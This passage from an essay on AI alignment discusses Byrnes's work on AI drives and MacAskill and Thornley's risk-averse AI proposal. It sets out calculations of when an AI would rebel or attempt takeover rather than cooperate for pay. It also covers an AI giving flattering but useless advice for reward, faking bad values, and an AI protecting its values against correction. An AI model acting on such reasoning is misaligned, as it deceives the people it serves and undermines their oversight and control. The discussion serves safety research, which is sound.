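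In 2025 he explained the difference partly by how people learn compassion. They learn it from people who are present, and they don't unlearn it when the people they could harm are far away. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he now thinks he was wrong to connect halted updates with kindness in general. A reward that responds to the right thing, in this case the belief that the aliens are happy, protects them. Halting updates without such a reward leads to things like phobias and risk aversion. For example, someone terrified of spiders may stay terrified after thousands of harmless ones.

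Programmers can't correct an AI with poorly aimed drives just by stopping its desires from changing at a good moment. Doing so would preserve only the desires it already has, so they couldn't expect it to be kind in situations it hasn't met.

Byrnes describes a similar dilemma about whole values. If programmers leave all of an AI's values open to change, even its view that torture is bad, they can't predict what it will want after great changes in technology and understanding. If they lock some values in, they prevent the AI from improving on them and make it brittle when the world changes. He used to reject plans for having either problem, but now thinks this was a mistake, since humanity would face both even if AGI were impossible.

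Here too he would mostly allow changes, and trust the AI to foresee and prevent those it would regret. A commenter similarly suggested an AI that predicts where a series of changes to itself would lead and refuses them if they would lead to torture. Either approach could work well for an AI that already hates torture. But the AI would protect a mistaken value just as carefully, so the programmers would still have to get the important values nearly right before the AI became good at protecting them.

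Byrnes would also postpone the problem by having the AI discuss new technologies with people instead of deploying them, which would keep the world familiar for longer. But he notes that an AI could transform its picture of the world just by thinking hard about philosophy.

### An AI that won't gamble

If programmers can't find every error, they might make the remaining ones less dangerous. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley propose training AIs to value each extra dollar less than the one before. Such an AI would choose a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. People would pay it to cooperate and let it spend the money more or less as it liked. If its values turned out to be wrong, it could use the money to pursue them safely on a small scale instead of risking everything on a rebellion.

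They suggest that the AI's satisfaction with a wealth of w dollars should be roughly

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

The AI's utility from x dollars, u(x), can never exceed 1 and is already above 0.9999 at $1,000, so owning the universe would be worth hardly any more to the AI than owning $1,000. Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and would leave the AI with nothing if it failed. Rebelling is then worth 0.5. Suppose also that the AI thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise. Cooperating for a payment of x dollars is then worth 0.51 × u(x), which exceeds 0.5 once x is about $394. At an interest rate of 10% a year, that is equivalent to a wage of about ten cents a day.

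The target allows an unusually large margin of error. If the 0.01 in the formula were 10,000 times too small, the payment would rise to about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which a company could still afford for the work of a superintelligence. An error in the other direction would do more harm. An AI that was much too cautious would steal $10 if it was almost sure to get away with it, rather than wait for a less certain $394.

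An AI's caution about money might also help programmers find errors. They could give the AI $1,000 and see what it bought. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, a reader asked whether rewarding AIs for revealing bad values would encourage them to acquire or fake such values. A co-author replied that the AI would get the money first and reveal its values through its spending.

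MacAskill and Thornley acknowledge that the proposal works only while the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to win a rebellion. An AI that was nearly certain of winning would rebel, so they want cautious AIs mainly as helpers before such powerful ones exist. Caution could also be dangerous in an AI that cared only about human welfare, because such an AI might try to wipe out humanity to avoid a tiny risk of an even worse fate. Forethought therefore advises against combining risk aversion with unconstrained welfare maximisation. Byrnes expects Sympathy Reward by itself to produce something close to such maximisation.

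Nobody knows whether caution learned with small sums would hold when an AI had the chance to take over the world. Programmers can at least reward caution accurately, because they can calculate which gamble the AI ought to choose. In the forum discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, an author reported small experiments on language models in which caution carried over from low stakes to high ones well but far from perfectly. A brain-like AGI would go on learning from its other rewards, so the updating dilemma would apply to its caution too.

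Other readers of the proposal worried that it might only delay rebellions until they were more likely to succeed. One argued that it conflicts with good motives, since solving alignment or arranging a slowdown also means taking risks. Another thought bolder AIs might be more useful in some ways, because a failed takeover would alarm people more than an AI's odd purchases. The author replied that AIs would attempt a takeover only if they had some real chance of success, perhaps more than 1%, and that this was a big risk to take for evidence.

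### Byrnes's objection to paying for good advice

Byrnes objected when a commenter recommended the idea to him. He imagines that Company A has a risk-averse superintelligence locked in a box, and that Company B may soon release a ruthless one that would kill everybody. Company A offers its AI $500 for a plan to prevent this. The AI can rebel, with a 50% chance of success. It can give bad advice that sounds good, collect the money and die later with everyone else. Or it can give honest advice, which people may reject.

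With MacAskill and Thornley's formula, $500 is worth about 0.99. If the AI can spend the money before any catastrophe, flattery (pleasing but useless advice) is worth 0.99 and rebellion 0.5. Honest advice is worth 0.99 times the chance that people accept it, so it never beats flattery, and it beats rebellion only if that chance is a little over half. Byrnes says that if the AI will risk a later catastrophe for $500 when this stops it from rebelling, it will also do so when this makes it flatter people.

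MacAskill and Thornley suggest paying for work of this kind later, once people can judge it. Delaying payment would seem to remove the reward for flattery, since nobody would be left to pay if flattery led to catastrophe. Byrnes doesn't think this would help, because honest advice would still have to be more promising than rebellion. He is pessimistic about that because he thinks protecting the world is very hard.

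The commenter replied that people should let the AI carry out its plan without approving each step, which could raise an honest plan's chance of working above 99%. Byrnes answered that an AI free to act in the world would no longer be confined, so it wouldn't need to rebel. He said it would probably stop Company B's AI to protect itself, but what happened to people would then depend on what it wanted.

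The commenter maintained that only the comparison between getting paid and rebelling successfully matters, and that an AI that controlled its own payments could be almost certain of getting them. Under the formula, the AI's attitude to a gamble also doesn't depend on how rich it already is. Both points seem right, and they answer Byrnes's worry that an AI with a hundred other sources of income would ignore what people offered. But risk aversion only discourages gambling, so it wouldn't deter an AI that could take what it wanted without any risk. The commenter granted that Byrnes had found a real flaw if handing everything over to AIs wouldn't keep people safe.

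### Designing reward functions

Neither testing nor caution removes the need for good drives, so Byrnes wants researchers to study how to write them. In 2025 he called for a new field, reward function design, whose central question would be what a mind ends up wanting after learning under a given reward function. He hopes for a kind of language in which researchers could write down a set of drives and see at a glance how they work and why. He would be surprised if the best set were the human one.

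Otherwise, developers will probably choose drives for other reasons. Byrnes expects many of them to use whatever reward function would make the most impressive publication. He also says that most people now working towards brain-like AGI either dismiss the risk of extinction or think it is easy to solve, and that they mostly favour publishing their code openly. A well-tested set of drives that anyone could copy might therefore do more good than warning developers.

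Some work of this kind exists outside neuroscience. A reader of *Reward Function Design*, a collection of starting points that Byrnes published in December 2025, recommended research on goals that would keep an AI useful while letting people shut it down. The method resembles nothing in the human brain. The reader noted that it assumes the AI tries to maximise its reward. It would therefore need the continued updating that Byrnes fears will lead AIs to exploit mistakes.

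Byrnes's next project is to study human personality. He thinks people differ in character partly because their innate drives differ in strength. Genes would then be like adjustable settings in an AI's source code, and an adult would be like the trained AI. Some adults care about the truth and respect what others want, while others flatter people or push them around. If researchers could trace such differences to particular drives, programmers would have some idea of which settings to choose.

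This is a good use of existing data, and it would show which drives need careful tuning within the human range. But that range is narrow. If the strength of sympathy varied between half and twice the average, personality research could show the effects of a fourfold difference, whereas in the earlier example the invention of one new drug lowered the safe setting to about a tenth. Everyone in the data also grew up among people of similar power, so what looks like honesty in a questionnaire could be pride or a well-founded fear of being caught.

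Progress may be slow. Byrnes spent 2024 working out how human social drives might operate and 2025 trying to apply the answer to AI. By his account, the work went quickly in the first year and much more slowly in the second.
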